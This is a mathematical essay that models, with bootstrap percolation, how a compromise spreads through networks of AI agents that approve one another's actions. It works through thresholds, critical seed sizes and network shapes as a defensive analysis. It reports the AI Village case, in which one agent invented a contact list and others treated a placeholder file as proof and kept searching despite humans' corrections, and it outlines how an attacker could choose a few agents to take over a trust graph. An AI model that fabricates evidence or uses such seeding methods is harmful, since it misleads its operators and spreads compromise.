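# Bootstrap percolation as a model of how compromise spreads among AI agents that trust one another

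## Agents that act on each other's word, and the bootstrap percolation model

Bootstrap percolation is a mathematical model of how a change of state spreads through a network. Some members start in the new state. Any other member switches once at least k of its neighbours are in the new state, and no member switches back. Physicists devised the model in the 1970s to study magnets, and mathematicians have since worked out much of its behaviour on grids, trees and random networks. In theory, the model also fits a group of AI agents that rely on one another's judgement. An agent here is a language model that acts through tools and messages and reads other agents' output.

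Six such agents might keep a company's software running, each looking after its own part of the system and able to install new versions of shared code there. Each agent installs a new version once two peers it trusts have approved it, without examining the version from scratch, and then passes on its own approval. This is reasonable because it saves a lot of repeated checking and no agent acts on the mistake of a single peer. If one of the six approves a version with a hidden back door, we can use the model to calculate exactly how many of the others will install it.

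Parts of this picture are already common. GitHub's *How Squad runs coordinated AI agents inside your repository* describes a ready-made team of agents for a single code project, built because design, implementation, testing and review are hard to coordinate. *Contagion Networks* (2026) notes that several well-known frameworks for building such teams, including AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev, rely on agents evaluating each other's outputs. A rule of exactly two approvals is an idealisation, though, and *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, found from conversations with industry that in mid-2026 organisations rarely connected their agents to one another by design, with coding the main exception. Elsewhere, agents mostly encountered each other through shared documents and calendars.

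### How a bad endorsement travels

Here, a compromised agent is one that endorses a harmful or false action. It may be following instructions an attacker planted in something it read, making an error, or pursuing a goal nobody gave it. The cause doesn't affect how compromise spreads, because the agent's peers see only the endorsement.

Reid and colleagues recount a case with no attacker. The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when one, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people and asked another, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name rather than object that there was no list. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The four agents searched for four days, while humans repeatedly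 told them that there was nothing to find.

After the first bad endorsement, a compromise can spread without any further break-ins. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) separates two routes by which a compromise can move through a fleet of agents. One runs along technical connections such as shared credentials. In the other, a compromised agent sends a request that looks authorised, and the receiving agent carries it out with its own legitimate permissions. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), which examines the security of agents that trade in financial markets, describes a very similar process called "propagation without compromise", in which agents that are working correctly amplify what a compromised one wrote. Reid and colleagues attribute part of the problem to training, since language models generally do not learn to question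 the authority behind an instruction. An agent that accepts an instruction without questioning its authority then endorses the action, and its peers cannot easily tell that endorsement from one based on a real check.

### The update rule

This case can be modeled as a trust graph, in which each agent is a point and a link runs from one agent to another if the second counts the first one's endorsements. "Trust" means only that an endorsement counts, and implies nothing about what a language model believes. In the simplest version, every link runs both ways, so linked agents count each other's endorsements. An agent's degree, d, is the number of peers whose endorsements it counts, and m is the number of those peers that have endorsed the action so far.

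The endorsement threshold, k, is the number of peers that must endorse before an agent accepts. It could be a written rule in the software around the agent, or merely a regularity in how the language model responds. The seed is the set of agents that are compromised at the start. Janson, Łuczak and colleagues (2010), in *Bootstrap percolation on the random graph $G_{n,p}$*, state the process for any fixed k of at least 2, and in the language of agents it goes like this:

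1. Mark every agent in the seed as accepting.
2. For each remaining agent, count m, the number of its peers that have accepted.
3. Every agent whose m has reached k now accepts. It stays that way, and its own peers count it from the next round on.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when a round adds nobody.

In symbols, let $S_0$ be the seed, $S_t$ the set of accepting agents after round t, and $N(i)$ the peers that agent i counts. Then

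$$S_{t+1} = S_t \cup \{\, i : |N(i) \cap S_t| \ge k \,\}.$$

Every round except the last adds at least one agent, so with n agents the process must stop within n rounds. The quantity of interest is the size of the final set, and the spread is a cascade if that set is much larger than the seed.

Mathematicians still use this definition, often with one part loosened. In *Seed thresholds and degree variance in heterogeneous bootstrap percolation with growing degrees* (2026), for instance, each member of the network has its own randomly drawn threshold, which is 2 for most members and 1 for a few.

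### Why the order of updates does not matter

Real agents act at different times rather than in rounds. One may answer its messages at once while another is busy for an hour, and a prediction that depended on who read what first would be of little use. Janson and colleagues therefore also describe the process one agent at a time. At each step, any accepting agent that has not yet done so gives a mark to each of its peers. An agent accepts when it receives its k-th mark, and can then give marks of its own. The final set of accepting agents is the same whatever order they go in.

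Suppose two runs start from the same seed but process the agents in different orders, and some agents accept in the first run but never in the second. Let X be the earliest of these to accept in the first run. At least k of X's peers had already accepted by then, and because X is the earliest exception, all of those peers also accept at some point in the second run. Agents never withdraw their acceptance, so X eventually has at least k accepting peers in the second run too and must accept, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument with the runs swapped shows that the two final sets are identical.

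The order in which messages arrive doesn't affect which agents end up accepting, because acceptance is permanent and further acceptances never make an agent refuse. Without the second property, order could matter. For example, an agent that accepts at two endorsements but grows suspicious at five would accept if it looked early and refuse if it looked late. In the model, delaying messages changes only how long the spread takes, so a delay helps only if someone uses the time to intervene.

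### Magnets, and the same process seen as removal

Chalupa, Leath and Reich introduced bootstrap percolation in 1979 as a simplified model of certain magnetic systems. *Dynamics of bootstrap percolation* (Shukla, 2009) explains that non-magnetic impurities mixed into a magnet replace some magnetic ions and leave some of the others with too few magnetic neighbours to stay magnetic. When those ions lose their magnetism, their neighbours have less support and can lose their magnetism in turn. Physicists therefore described the process as removal. They fill the sites of a lattice at random, then keep deleting every site that has too few filled neighbours until the remaining sites are stable. Shukla notes that the order of deletion is irrelevant here too, because deleting one site cannot save another that already has too few filled neighbours.

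The spread of acceptance can equally be described as the removal of agents from the network. An agent with d peers holds out as long as fewer than k of them have accepted, which means at least d − k + 1 are also holding out. Removing the seed, and then repeatedly removing every agent with fewer than d − k + 1 remaining peers, leaves exactly the agents that never accept. *Bootstrap percolation on random graphs* (Janson, Łuczak and colleagues, 2011) uses this version for networks in which every agent has the same number of peers. The removal version makes it easier to see how much support a refusal needs. With ten peers and k = 3, an agent holds out only while at least eight of them do.

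Sociologists had arrived at the idea of thresholds independently. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) traces it to work that Granovetter and Schelling each published in 1978. In that work, each person joins in once enough others have, so a few "seeds" set off a chain of adoption.

### Six agents, two endorsements

The six agents that look after the company's software are A, B, C, D, E and F. Each needs two endorsements, so k = 2. The links, all mutual, are A–C, B–C, A–D, C–D, C–E, D–E and E–F.

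If only A is compromised, C and D each have one endorsement for the bad version, because both count A, but each needs two. No other agent has any, so the compromise does not spread.

Now let both A and B be compromised. The table follows the value of m for each agent that has not yet accepted.

| After round | Accepting agents | m for C | m for D | m for E | m for F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (seed) | A, B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
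| 1 | A, B, C | accepted | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D | accepted | accepted | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E | accepted | accepted | accepted | 1 |

C accepts first, on the word of A and B. That gives D its second endorsement, and D's acceptance then gives E its second. E has no link to either compromised agent, but it installs the back door on the word of two peers that nobody attacked. F counts endorsements only from E, so its m can never reach 2. F will therefore never accept the back door on its peers' word, but it would never accept a legitimate update that way either.

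The outcome depends on which agents are compromised as well as how many. If the two compromised agents are B and F, the compromise doesn't spread, because B links only to C and F links only to E, so C and E each get just one endorsement. Yet adding any third compromised agent converts the entire network, so a group in which nothing is spreading can still be one endorsement away from total failure. For example, if A is the third, C accepts in the first round, and D and E both accept in the second.

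### One contact or several

If k is 1 in the same network, A alone converts C and D in the first round, B and E in the second, and F in the third. Centola and Macy call this kind of spread, where a single exposure is enough, simple contagion. Most infectious diseases spread this way, and so does news, since someone who hears a football result needs no second source before passing it on. When a step is costly or risky, or a claim is hard to believe, people may want confirmation from two or more sources. Centola and Macy call this complex contagion.

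In bootstrap percolation, the spread of compromise depends on the number of different sources, not the number of exposures. With a threshold of two, A may endorse the bad version a hundred times, but C still counts one endorsement, so the repetition has no effect. Repeated exposure does matter for a disease. If each contact with a sick person carries a 10 per cent risk of infection, ten contacts with the same person carry a risk of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Janson and colleagues think bootstrap percolation is a poor model for ordinary diseases and perhaps a better one for rumours and beliefs, and they cite Lewis Carroll's line "What I tell you three times is true". The line does not quite fit the model, which would require three different speakers rather than one speaker repeating the claim.

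Some researchers treat AI agents as a population open to infection. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* tests whether an outbreak can occur by multiplying the number of agents that read each message by the probability that a reader both follows it and passes it on. If the product is above 1, each compromised agent compromises more than one other on average, and a single agent can start an outbreak. On a forum where every agent reads every post, each message reaches every other agent, and by that paper's figures more than ten agents are enough to raise the product above 1 for even the most resistant language model. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses a similar product and adds recovery, so an agent spreads its rogue state only until it corrects itself or someone resets it.

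By this reasoning, compromise cannot spread from a single agent when k is 2 or more. Every other agent has at most one compromised peer, which is fewer than k, so the first round adds nobody. This holds for a network of any size, however many agents count the compromised one as a peer. Long-range links do not help it spread either. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) observes that such links, which speed up simple contagion, may be useless for complex contagion because each delivers only a single exposure. Compromise can spread from a larger seed, but how large the seed must be depends on the size and density of the network.

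So the basic model predicts that one compromised agent converts no others. That doesn't fit well with what happened in the AI Village, where four agents lost four days because of something one agent made up. Sonnet acted on the word of a single peer, a threshold of 1, and the other agents could then mistake the file it created for a second, independent confirmation. Either agents that seem to require several endorsements will often settle for one, or something supplies the missing endorsements.

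The prediction follows strictly from the model's assumptions. The model assumes that links stay fixed while the process runs and that each agent's threshold is the same regardless of the action or who endorses it. An agent always accepts once it has k endorsements, never accepts with fewer, and never reverses its acceptance. Each endorsement counts separately, so in the example D counted A and C as two endorsements even though C had relied on A. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) remark in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* that models of social contagion usually assume their adoption rule in this way. There is less need to assume the rule for language models. Baumann and Starnini (2026) point out in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* that a researcher can tell an agent how many of its contacts have already acted,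 ask it to choose, and repeat the question as often as necessary.

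## Theory: how many compromised agents a cascade needs

When every agent requires two or more endorsements, one compromised agent can't convert any others, but a large enough group converts them all. The critical size of that group depends on whose endorsements each agent counts. Mathematicians have the most complete answer for a random network, in which each possible link between n agents exists independently with the same probability p, so an agent has about np peers on average. Nobody would design a trust graph this way, but it is the easiest case in which to see why a critical size exists.

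### The bottleneck in a random network

Janson and colleagues located the line for every fixed k of at least 2. Their argument uses the one-at-a-time version of the process, in which accepting agents take turns at marking their peers. Let a be the number of seeds, and suppose that t agents have had their turn. Any other agent links to each of those t with probability p. While tp is small, the probability that it has received at least k marks is about $(tp)^k/k!$, so the number of agents that have accepted by then is about

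$$A(t) \approx a + n\,\frac{(tp)^k}{k!}.$$

Of the A(t) compromised agents, t have had their turn and A(t) − t are still waiting. The spread stops as soon as none are waiting, that is, when A(t) = t.

For k = 2, the number waiting is $a + np^2t^2/2 - t$. This queue shrinks at first, because every turn uses up one waiting agent and hardly anyone else has two marks yet. But agents with a single mark accumulate in the meantime. Each further mark is more likely to be somebody's second, and eventually a turn adds more than one agent to the queue on average. The queue is shortest at $t = 1/(np^2)$, when $a - 1/(2np^2)$ agents are left in it. To get through the bottleneck, a spread needs a seed larger than

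$$a_c = \frac{1}{2np^2}.$$

This is the critical seed size. For general k, the bottleneck comes at $t_c$, and the critical seed size is a fixed share of it:

$$t_c = \left(\frac{(k-1)!}{np^k}\right)^{1/(k-1)}, \qquad a_c = \left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)t_c.$$

In a network of 10,000 agents with 20 peers each on average, p = 0.002. If k = 2, the critical seed size is 12.5. If ten randomly placed agents are compromised, the queue runs out after about 14 turns, and the spread ends with four more agents converted. If fifteen are compromised, two or three agents are still waiting at the bottleneck after 25 turns. More than ten are waiting by turn 50, and the queue then grows until the whole network has accepted.

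The theorem holds when p is much larger than 1/n and much smaller than $n^{-1/k}$. For 10,000 agents and k = 2, that means a mean degree well above 1 and well below 100. A seed clearly above the critical size then converts nearly everyone, with a probability that approaches 1 as the network grows. The exceptions are mostly agents with fewer than k peers, and at a mean degree of 20 there are unlikely to be any. A seed clearly below the critical size grows to at most k/(k − 1) times its initial size, which is double for k = 2 and one and a half times for k = 3. For k = 2, a seed comes close to doubling only when it is just below the critical size, and six seeds in the example would end up as about seven.

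| Mean degree (n = 10,000) | k | Critical seed size | Share of all agents | Largest spread that still stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | about 13 | 0.13% | about 25 |
| 20 | 3 | about 105 | 1.1% | about 160 |
| 40 | 2 | about 3 | 0.03% | about 6 |

A cascade either stops by about the size in the last column or reaches almost every agent. Janson and colleagues find that when seeds are added one at a time, a single extra seed takes the final size from about $t_c$ to about n. In the first row, that is a jump from 25 agents to 10,000. Because acceptance is permanent in the model, thirteen faults spread over a year have the same effect as thirteen on one day. But they must all endorse the same bad action. If each of the thirteen agents endorses a different one, each is a separate seed of size 1, and none of them spreads.

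### How far to trust the numbers

These formulas describe very large networks, so they are only approximate for 10,000 agents. Janson and colleagues give a more precise version. At mean degree 20, it still gives 13 seeds for k = 2 but raises the number for k = 3 from 105 to about 122. They also show that the tipping point varies from one random network to the next, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{a_c/(k-1)}$, or about 3.5 seeds in the first row of the table.

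The third row is the least reliable. A mean degree of 40 is close to the upper end of the theorem's range for k = 2, where the first few steps largely determine whether the compromise spreads. Janson and colleagues treat this case separately, as a random walk in which the queue can empty by chance even if it would have grown on average. Under this model, with 10,000 agents and 40 peers each, three random seeds have about a 6 per cent chance of taking over, and four have about a one in five chance. An even chance requires five or six. For the same reason, the figure of 13 at mean degree 20 should be a few seeds higher. These corrections don't change the order of magnitude, and a handful of compromised agents in ten thousand is still enough.

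The results differ outside the theorem's range. When p is much larger than $n^{-1/k}$, any k compromised agents are enough to compromise the entire network. When the mean degree stays fixed as the network grows, a cascade needs a fixed share of all agents. In that case, for k = 2, increasing the size of the seed causes a sudden jump in the final number of accepting agents only if the mean degree is above 3. In a sparser network, the number rises smoothly.

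For anyone designing a trust graph, the formula's dependence on density matters most. With k = 2, doubling the number of peers per agent cuts the critical seed size to a quarter. Raising k from 2 to 3 at mean degree 20 multiplies the critical seed size by eight or nine. Growing the network can raise or lower it. If each agent keeps 20 peers while the population grows tenfold, the critical seed size also grows tenfold. If each agent instead keeps the same fraction of the population as peers, as it might on a shared forum, the critical seed size shrinks to a tenth. A forum that was safe with a thousand agents may therefore not be safe with ten thousand.

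A cascade that has passed the bottleneck also leaves little time to react. In the example where each agent has 20 peers and k = 2, the average path from 20 seeds reaches about 28, 35, 43, 55 and 77 accepting agents in the first five rounds. It reaches roughly 130, 290, 1,150 and 6,700 in the next four, and all agents in the tenth. During the first five rounds, the spread involves fewer than a hundred agents and looks much like one that is about to die out.

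### When an attacker chooses the seeds

Random placement is a reasonable assumption for independent faults, but an attacker who can see the trust graph would pick the agents whose compromise does the most damage. A set of seeds is called contagious if it eventually converts the whole network. The smallest possible contagious set has k members, because fewer than k seeds convert nobody.

Feige, Krivelevich and Reichman (2016), in *Contagious Sets in Random Graphs*, asked how small a contagious set a random network normally has. If d is the mean degree, the critical size for random seeds is of order $n/d^{k/(k-1)}$, and they proved that the smallest contagious set is of order

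$$\frac{n}{d^{k/(k-1)}\log d},$$

so a clever choice saves a factor of about log d. Their proof includes a recipe for finding such a set. For k = 2, it begins with a small group of compromised agents and looks at all of their peers, each of which already has one endorsement. Some of those peers happen to be linked to one another in clusters. Compromising one member of a cluster converts all of it, since each member has one endorsement from the original group and gets the second from a neighbour inside the cluster. The attacker takes the largest clusters first and then repeats the procedure from the enlarged group.

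A computer can carry out this recipe quickly on most random networks. But on an arbitrary network, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method is guaranteed to find a contagious set close in size to the smallest one. This makes it hard for a defender to certify that no small contagious set exists, and it offers little protection against an attacker, who needs only one that is small enough.

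The constants in this result are too loose to be useful in the running example. For k = 2, Feige and colleagues show that the smallest contagious set of a large network has between $n/(6d^2\log_2 d)$ and $13n/(d^2\log_2 d)$ agents. For 10,000 agents with 20 peers each, the bounds are about 1 and 75, but about 13 random seeds are already enough to cause a cascade. *Large deviations for subcritical bootstrap percolation on the random graph* (2017) later improved the lower bound.

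A sharper result exists for the extreme case, in which the attacker compromises exactly k agents. Angel and Kolesnik (2016), in *Thresholds for contagious sets in random graphs*, found the link probability at which a random network first contains k agents that can take all of it:

$$p_c = \left(\frac{\alpha_k}{n(\ln n)^{k-1}}\right)^{1/k}, \qquad \alpha_k = (k-1)!\left(\frac{k-1}{k}\right)^{2(k-1)}.$$

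Below this value, no set of k agents converts more than order ln n agents. A rough calculation explains why the constant is 1/4 for k = 2. To leading order, a given pair of agents takes over with probability $e^{-a_c}$, where $a_c = 1/(2np^2)$ is again the critical size for random seeds. There are about n²/2 pairs, so the expected number of successful pairs passes 1 roughly when $a_c$ drops below 2 ln n, that is, when $p^2$ rises above $1/(4n\ln n)$.

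For 10,000 agents, this puts the threshold at a mean degree of about 16.5. The example, with 20 peers per agent, is above it, so the theorem suggests that two chosen agents could start a cascade that would take about thirteen random ones. Again, the network is rather small for the theorem. The leading-order estimate gives nearly 200 such pairs, but a fuller calculation with Angel and Kolesnik's branching process lowers the expected number to roughly one, so a particular network may have none. Successful triples are far more common, so it is safer to say that two or three chosen agents are enough.

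With k = 3, the threshold rises to a mean degree of about 77, so three compromised agents should not be able to take over a network in which agents have 20 peers each, however well the attacker chooses them. Requiring a third endorsement removes the attack that needs the fewest compromised agents, and it also raises the number of random faults the network can tolerate.

Small teams are usually densely connected, so a different result applies. *Contagious Sets in Dense Graphs* (2015) shows that if every agent links to at least half of the network, some pair of agents is contagious for k = 2. For example, in any team of six where everyone is linked to at least three others, some two agents can compromise the other four. Requiring two endorsements therefore protects such a team against one compromised agent, but not necessarily against two or more.

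### Grids, where all the links are local

In a random network, two peers of the same agent rarely have other peers in common. In a square grid they often do, because each agent's only peers are its four nearest neighbours. Agents might form a network like this if each one only checked work adjacent to its own.

Holroyd (2002), in *Sharp Metastability Threshold for Two-Dimensional Bootstrap Percolation*, determined the critical share of random seeds for k = 2 on a grid of L by L agents. As L grows, it approaches

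$$\frac{\pi^2}{18\ln L} \approx \frac{0.548}{\ln L}.$$

A takeover starts from what physicists call a critical droplet, a square block of accepting agents large enough that it almost never stops growing. Each agent just outside a block has one accepting neighbour inside it. If the row alongside the block contains a seed, the agents next to that seed have a second accepting neighbour, and acceptance spreads along the entire row. Each added row makes the block larger, so later rows are longer and more likely to contain a seed. Whether the network is taken over depends on whether a critical droplet forms anywhere, and a larger grid has more places for one to form. The critical share therefore falls as the grid grows, but only slowly, since halving it requires squaring the number of agents.

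For 10,000 agents, L is 100 and Holroyd's formula gives 12 per cent, or about 1,200 seeds. The true figure is probably less than half of that. Before Holroyd's proof, physicists simulated grids of up to 28,800 by 28,800 and estimated the formula's constant at 0.245 instead of 0.548, which would mean about 530 seeds. The simulations were sound, but convergence is so slow that even these grids were far too small to show the limiting behaviour. *Bootstrap percolation is local* (Hartarsky and Teixeira, 2024) reports that simulation estimates of such constants are typically off by more than 50 per cent, and derives the next term in the formula. At a seed share of 5 per cent, this correction is about three times as large as the main term. The theorem about infinite grids is therefore a poor guide to a fleet of ten thousand agents, and simulating that fleet would not reliably predict the behaviour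 of a hundred million.

An attacker who chooses the seeds needs more of them on a grid than on a random network. Hartarsky and Teixeira include the classic proof, which tracks the boundary of the accepting region, meaning the sides where an accepting agent meets a non-accepting one or the edge of the grid. An agent needs at least two accepting neighbours before it accepts, so each new acceptance removes at least two sides from the boundary and adds at most two, and the boundary never grows. Each seed contributes at most four sides at the start, and an L × L grid in which every agent accepts has a boundary of 4L, so the attacker needs at least L seeds. A diagonal line of L agents is enough. For 10,000 agents that is 100 chosen seeds, compared with two or three in the random network with 20 peers each.

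With k = 3, the grid becomes nearly immune. Each agent in a two-by-two block has two neighbours inside the block and only two outside. If all four agents start honest, none of them can ever receive three bad endorsements. The critical share of seeds on an infinite grid is therefore 100 per cent. A trust graph could have the same property if small groups of agents mostly counted one another's endorsements and k were set too high for endorsements from outside the group to suffice. Such a group would be just as closed to correct information that starts elsewhere.

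### Equal numbers of peers, and hubs

Part of the difference between the grid and the random network comes from the number of peers and part from how local the links are. To separate the two, we can give every agent exactly d peers and choose them at random. *Noise sensitivity in bootstrap percolation* (2015) restates a theorem by Balogh and Pittel for this case. The critical share of seeds is

$$1 - \min_{0<y<1}\frac{y}{\Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(d-1,\,1-y) < k]},$$

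where Bin(d − 1, 1 − y) is the number of accepting agents among d − 1 peers if each has accepted with probability 1 − y. With four peers each and k = 2, the formula gives one ninth, or about 1,110 seeds in 10,000. The simulation constant for a grid with the same number of peers suggests about half as many. Local overlap seems to help a spread that needs two endorsements, because two accepting agents that are close together are likely to have a neighbour in common.

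If every agent has 20 peers, the formula gives about 15 seeds for k = 2 and 142 for k = 3, slightly more than the 13 and 122 for a random network with the same average. In the random network some agents have 30 peers and some have 10, and the well-connected ones accept sooner and pass their acceptance on to more agents. Giving every agent the same number of peers therefore makes a cascade slightly harder to start.

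The effect is much larger when a few agents have hundreds of times as many peers as the rest. Amini and Fountoulakis (2011), in *Bootstrap percolation in power-law random graphs*, studied networks in which the share of agents with d peers falls off like $d^{-\beta}$, with β between 2 and 3. They mention measurements of about 2.6 for the routers of the Internet and 2.1 for incoming links on the World Wide Web. In these networks the average agent may have only a few peers, but the largest hub can have about $n^{1/(\beta-1)}$ of them. When it does, the critical number of random seeds is of order

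$$n^{(\beta-2)/(\beta-1)}.$$

With β = 2.5 and 10,000 agents, this comes to about 22 agents. The result gives only the order of magnitude, and a seed well above it is sure to convert some fixed share of the agents, but not necessarily nearly all of them. A seed can spread here even if its share of the population shrinks toward zero as the population grows, whereas in a sparse random network it must be a fixed share to spread at all.

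The formula does not contain $k$. With $a$ random seeds, the largest hub has about $a \cdot n^{1/(\beta-1)}/n$ of them among its peers, and this number passes 1 just when $a$ reaches the critical order. Increasing the number of seeds by a constant factor is then enough to give the hub $k$ bad endorsements, for any fixed $k$. The hubs are also densely linked, so once some of them accept, the others follow and spread the acceptance to the rest of the network. If the seeds are chosen among the hubs, Amini and Fountoulakis show that their number can grow arbitrarily slowly with $n$ and still be enough.

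Raising the endorsement threshold for everyone is therefore a weak defence when a trust graph has large hubs. Limiting the number of peers does more. In the example, capping the peers each agent may count at about 100, when the largest hub would otherwise have about 460, raises the critical order from 22 to about 32 for k = 2 and 46 for k = 3, so the choice of k matters again. Another option is to reduce the number of agents a hub trusts without reducing the number that trust it. The theorem assumes that links are mutual, so a hub trusted by hundreds of agents also counts endorsements from hundreds, and random faults can reach it through them. A release manager that thousands of agents trust, but that acts only on the word of three carefully protected reviewers, is not exposed in this way, though it remains an excellent target for a direct attack.

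### Requiring half of one's peers

So far, k has been a fixed number, and every added link has made a cascade easier. A rule that asks for the endorsement of half of an agent's peers turns this around. Holmgren, Juškevičius and Kettle (2015), in *Majority Bootstrap Percolation on G(n,p)*, studied the rule on random networks with enough links to be connected, which for 10,000 agents means a mean degree above roughly 9. They found that the critical seed size is approximately

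$$\frac{n}{2}\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{\ln d}{d}}\right).$$

Under a majority rule, a cascade needs about 3,100 initially compromised agents out of 10,000 when each agent has 20 peers, compared with 13 under a rule of two endorsements. With 100 peers each, it needs about 3,900, and the number approaches half of the network as the number of peers increases. *Majority bootstrap percolation on the random graph G(n,p)* (Stefánsson and Vallier, 2015) had already shown by a different method that initially compromised agents cannot take over under this rule if their share of the network shrinks to zero as the network grows.

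The critical size is below one half because the number of compromised peers varies by chance from agent to agent. If 31 per cent of all agents are compromised, an agent with 20 peers has about six compromised ones on average and needs ten to accept. A small minority have ten or more, and they accept in the first round. This slightly raises the other agents' counts, so some that were just short of ten accept next, and the process repeats. With more peers, the compromised share of each agent's peers is closer to the share among all agents, so the seed has to be closer to one half. *Majority bootstrap percolation on the permutahedron and other high-dimensional graphs* (2025) finds a similar result, a sharp threshold near one half, for a broad class of other well-connected networks in which every agent has the same number of peers.

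The majority rule therefore looks far better than a fixed k, at least against random seeds in a dense network. But correct information would need the same 3,100 initial supporters to spread by endorsement alone. The protection also depends on agents having many peers, because an agent with only two needs just one endorsement to reach half.

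## Theory: how a single compromised agent can be enough

A single compromised agent converts nobody if every other agent needs endorsements from two peers and no honest agent happens to make the same mistake, but these conditions are easy to break.

### When some agents are easier to convince

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, asked what happens when the people in a crowd need different numbers of others to act before they join in. In the best-known example, 100 people might join a riot, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

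*Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* works through a ten-member example that applies directly to ten agents that all count one another's endorsements. The agent with threshold 0 is the compromised one, since it endorses the bad version unprompted. The agent with threshold 1 accepts after that one endorsement, the agent with threshold 2 accepts after two, and the spread continues until all ten have accepted. The agents' average threshold is 4.5, so they are not especially gullible.

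Raising a single threshold from 1 to 2 stops the cascade. The compromised agent still endorses the bad version, but every other agent now needs at least two endorsements, so none follow. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a mob of radicals in one of his two crowds and a lone troublemaker in the other, although the crowds differ by one person in a hundred. For the same reason, a whole team installing a back door is weak evidence that its agents are individually easy to fool.

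In general, let F(r) be the number of agents whose threshold is at most r. If r agents have accepted by the end of one round, F(r) have accepted by the end of the next, and the spread stops at the first r for which F(r) = r. One compromised agent therefore takes over a fully connected team only if, for every r smaller than the team, more than r agents have a threshold of r or less. A team with five thresholds of 0 and five of 9 also averages 4.5, but only five of its agents have a threshold of 5 or less, so the spread stops at half the team.

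Granovetter also considered a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 25. As the standard deviation rises to about 12.2, the final number of rioters increases gradually to about six. Just above that standard deviation, the number jumps to nearly 100. Random differences in who joins a crowd can matter as much. If crowds of 100 are drawn at random from a large population with evenly spaced thresholds, 37 per cent of them contain nobody with threshold 0, and another 14 per cent contain one such person but nobody with threshold 1. Half of the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, while others from the same population riot on a large scale. An operator who assembles teams from a mixed pool of models could find that one team resists an attack that takes over another.

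A small minority of easily convinced agents can let a single compromised agent take over a large trust graph. In the random network of 10,000 agents with 20 peers each, the critical seed size is about 13 if every agent requires two endorsements. If a share f of the agents accept on one endorsement instead, each compromised agent immediately converts about 20f of them, and the critical seed size is multiplied by roughly (1 − 20f)². It falls to about 2 when f is 3 per cent and to about half an agent when f is 4 per cent, at which point a single seed can take over if the first few steps happen to go well. Above 5 per cent, each easily convinced agent has on average more than one other such agent among its peers, and these agents can spread the compromise across the network by themselves.

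*Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* also gives an exact test for whether a network can withstand any seed of a given size, including when some peers carry more weight than others. For a seed of one, a network passes if no agent would accept on the endorsement of its most influential peer alone. A network with a written rule requiring two endorsements can still fail if one agent counts its release manager's approval as two. If a network fails, some compromised agent could convert at least one other, but the spread may end there.

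### When agents require a share of their peers

*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) replaces the fixed number of endorsements with a fraction φ, so an agent accepts once at least that fraction of its peers have endorsed. Watts reasoned that the more signals a decision maker receives, the less each one matters. If φ is one quarter, an agent with 12 peers needs three endorsements, but an agent with four peers or fewer needs only one. Watts calls an agent vulnerable if a single endorsement is enough, which requires a degree d of at most 1/φ.

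A single seed can only start by converting vulnerable agents. To see whether the spread continues, follow a link from an accepting agent to one of its peers. Let $p_d$ be the share of agents with d peers and z the mean degree. An agent with twice as many links is twice as likely to be at the end of a given link, so the peer has degree d with probability $d\,p_d/z$. If it is vulnerable, it accepts and exposes its d − 1 other peers. The spread can therefore grow without limit in a large network if each exposure leads to more than one new exposure on average:

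$$\frac{1}{z}\sum_{d\,\le\,1/\varphi} d(d-1)\,p_d \;>\; 1.$$

This is Watts's condition for a global cascade, one that reaches a fixed share of even an infinite network. For a random network, it gives the following ranges.

| Share of peers required (φ) | Agents that yield to one endorsement | Mean degrees at which one random seed can start a global cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | those with 1 or 2 peers | none |
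| 1/3 | up to 3 peers | none |
| 1/4 | up to 4 peers | about 1.1 to 3.9 |
| 0.18 | up to 5 peers | about 1.0 to 5.8 |
| 1/10 | up to 10 peers | about 1.0 to 13.7 |

Below the lower limit, most agents are vulnerable, but the network consists of small fragments, so the compromise cannot spread far. Above the upper limit, the network is well connected, but most agents have so many peers that one endorsement is too small a share to convince them. The few vulnerable agents are too isolated from one another to sustain a spread. If each agent requires endorsements from a third of its peers, a single seed cannot take over a random network at any density, even though some agents still yield to one endorsement.

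Watts checked the condition by simulating networks of 10,000 agents with one random seed each, and the simulated limits were close to the predicted ones. Once a cascade gets going, it usually spreads far beyond the vulnerable agents. After the vulnerable agents accept, the others start to see several endorsements at once and accept too.

Within the range, whether a global cascade starts still depends on which agent is the seed. For φ = 0.18, the same reasoning gives a random seed an 87 per cent chance of starting one at a mean degree of 4, and a 38 per cent chance at 5.5. At a mean degree of 5.5, a compromised agent with 15 peers has a 74 per cent chance, because each extra link could reach the connected vulnerable agents. Closer to the upper limit, cascades become very rare but not smaller. In one set of 1,000 simulated trials there, Watts saw only one large cascade, which spread to the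 whole network. An operator who tested that system a few hundred times would probably conclude that it was safe.

Hubs are easy to convert under a fixed threshold but are among the hardest agents to convert under this rule. Watts found that networks with a few very large hubs are less vulnerable to a random seed than random networks with the same mean degree. He also found that a seed on a hub is far more dangerous than one on an average agent. Varied thresholds make the network more vulnerable, because an agent with a low threshold can be easy to convert even if it has many peers, and it can then spread its acceptance widely.

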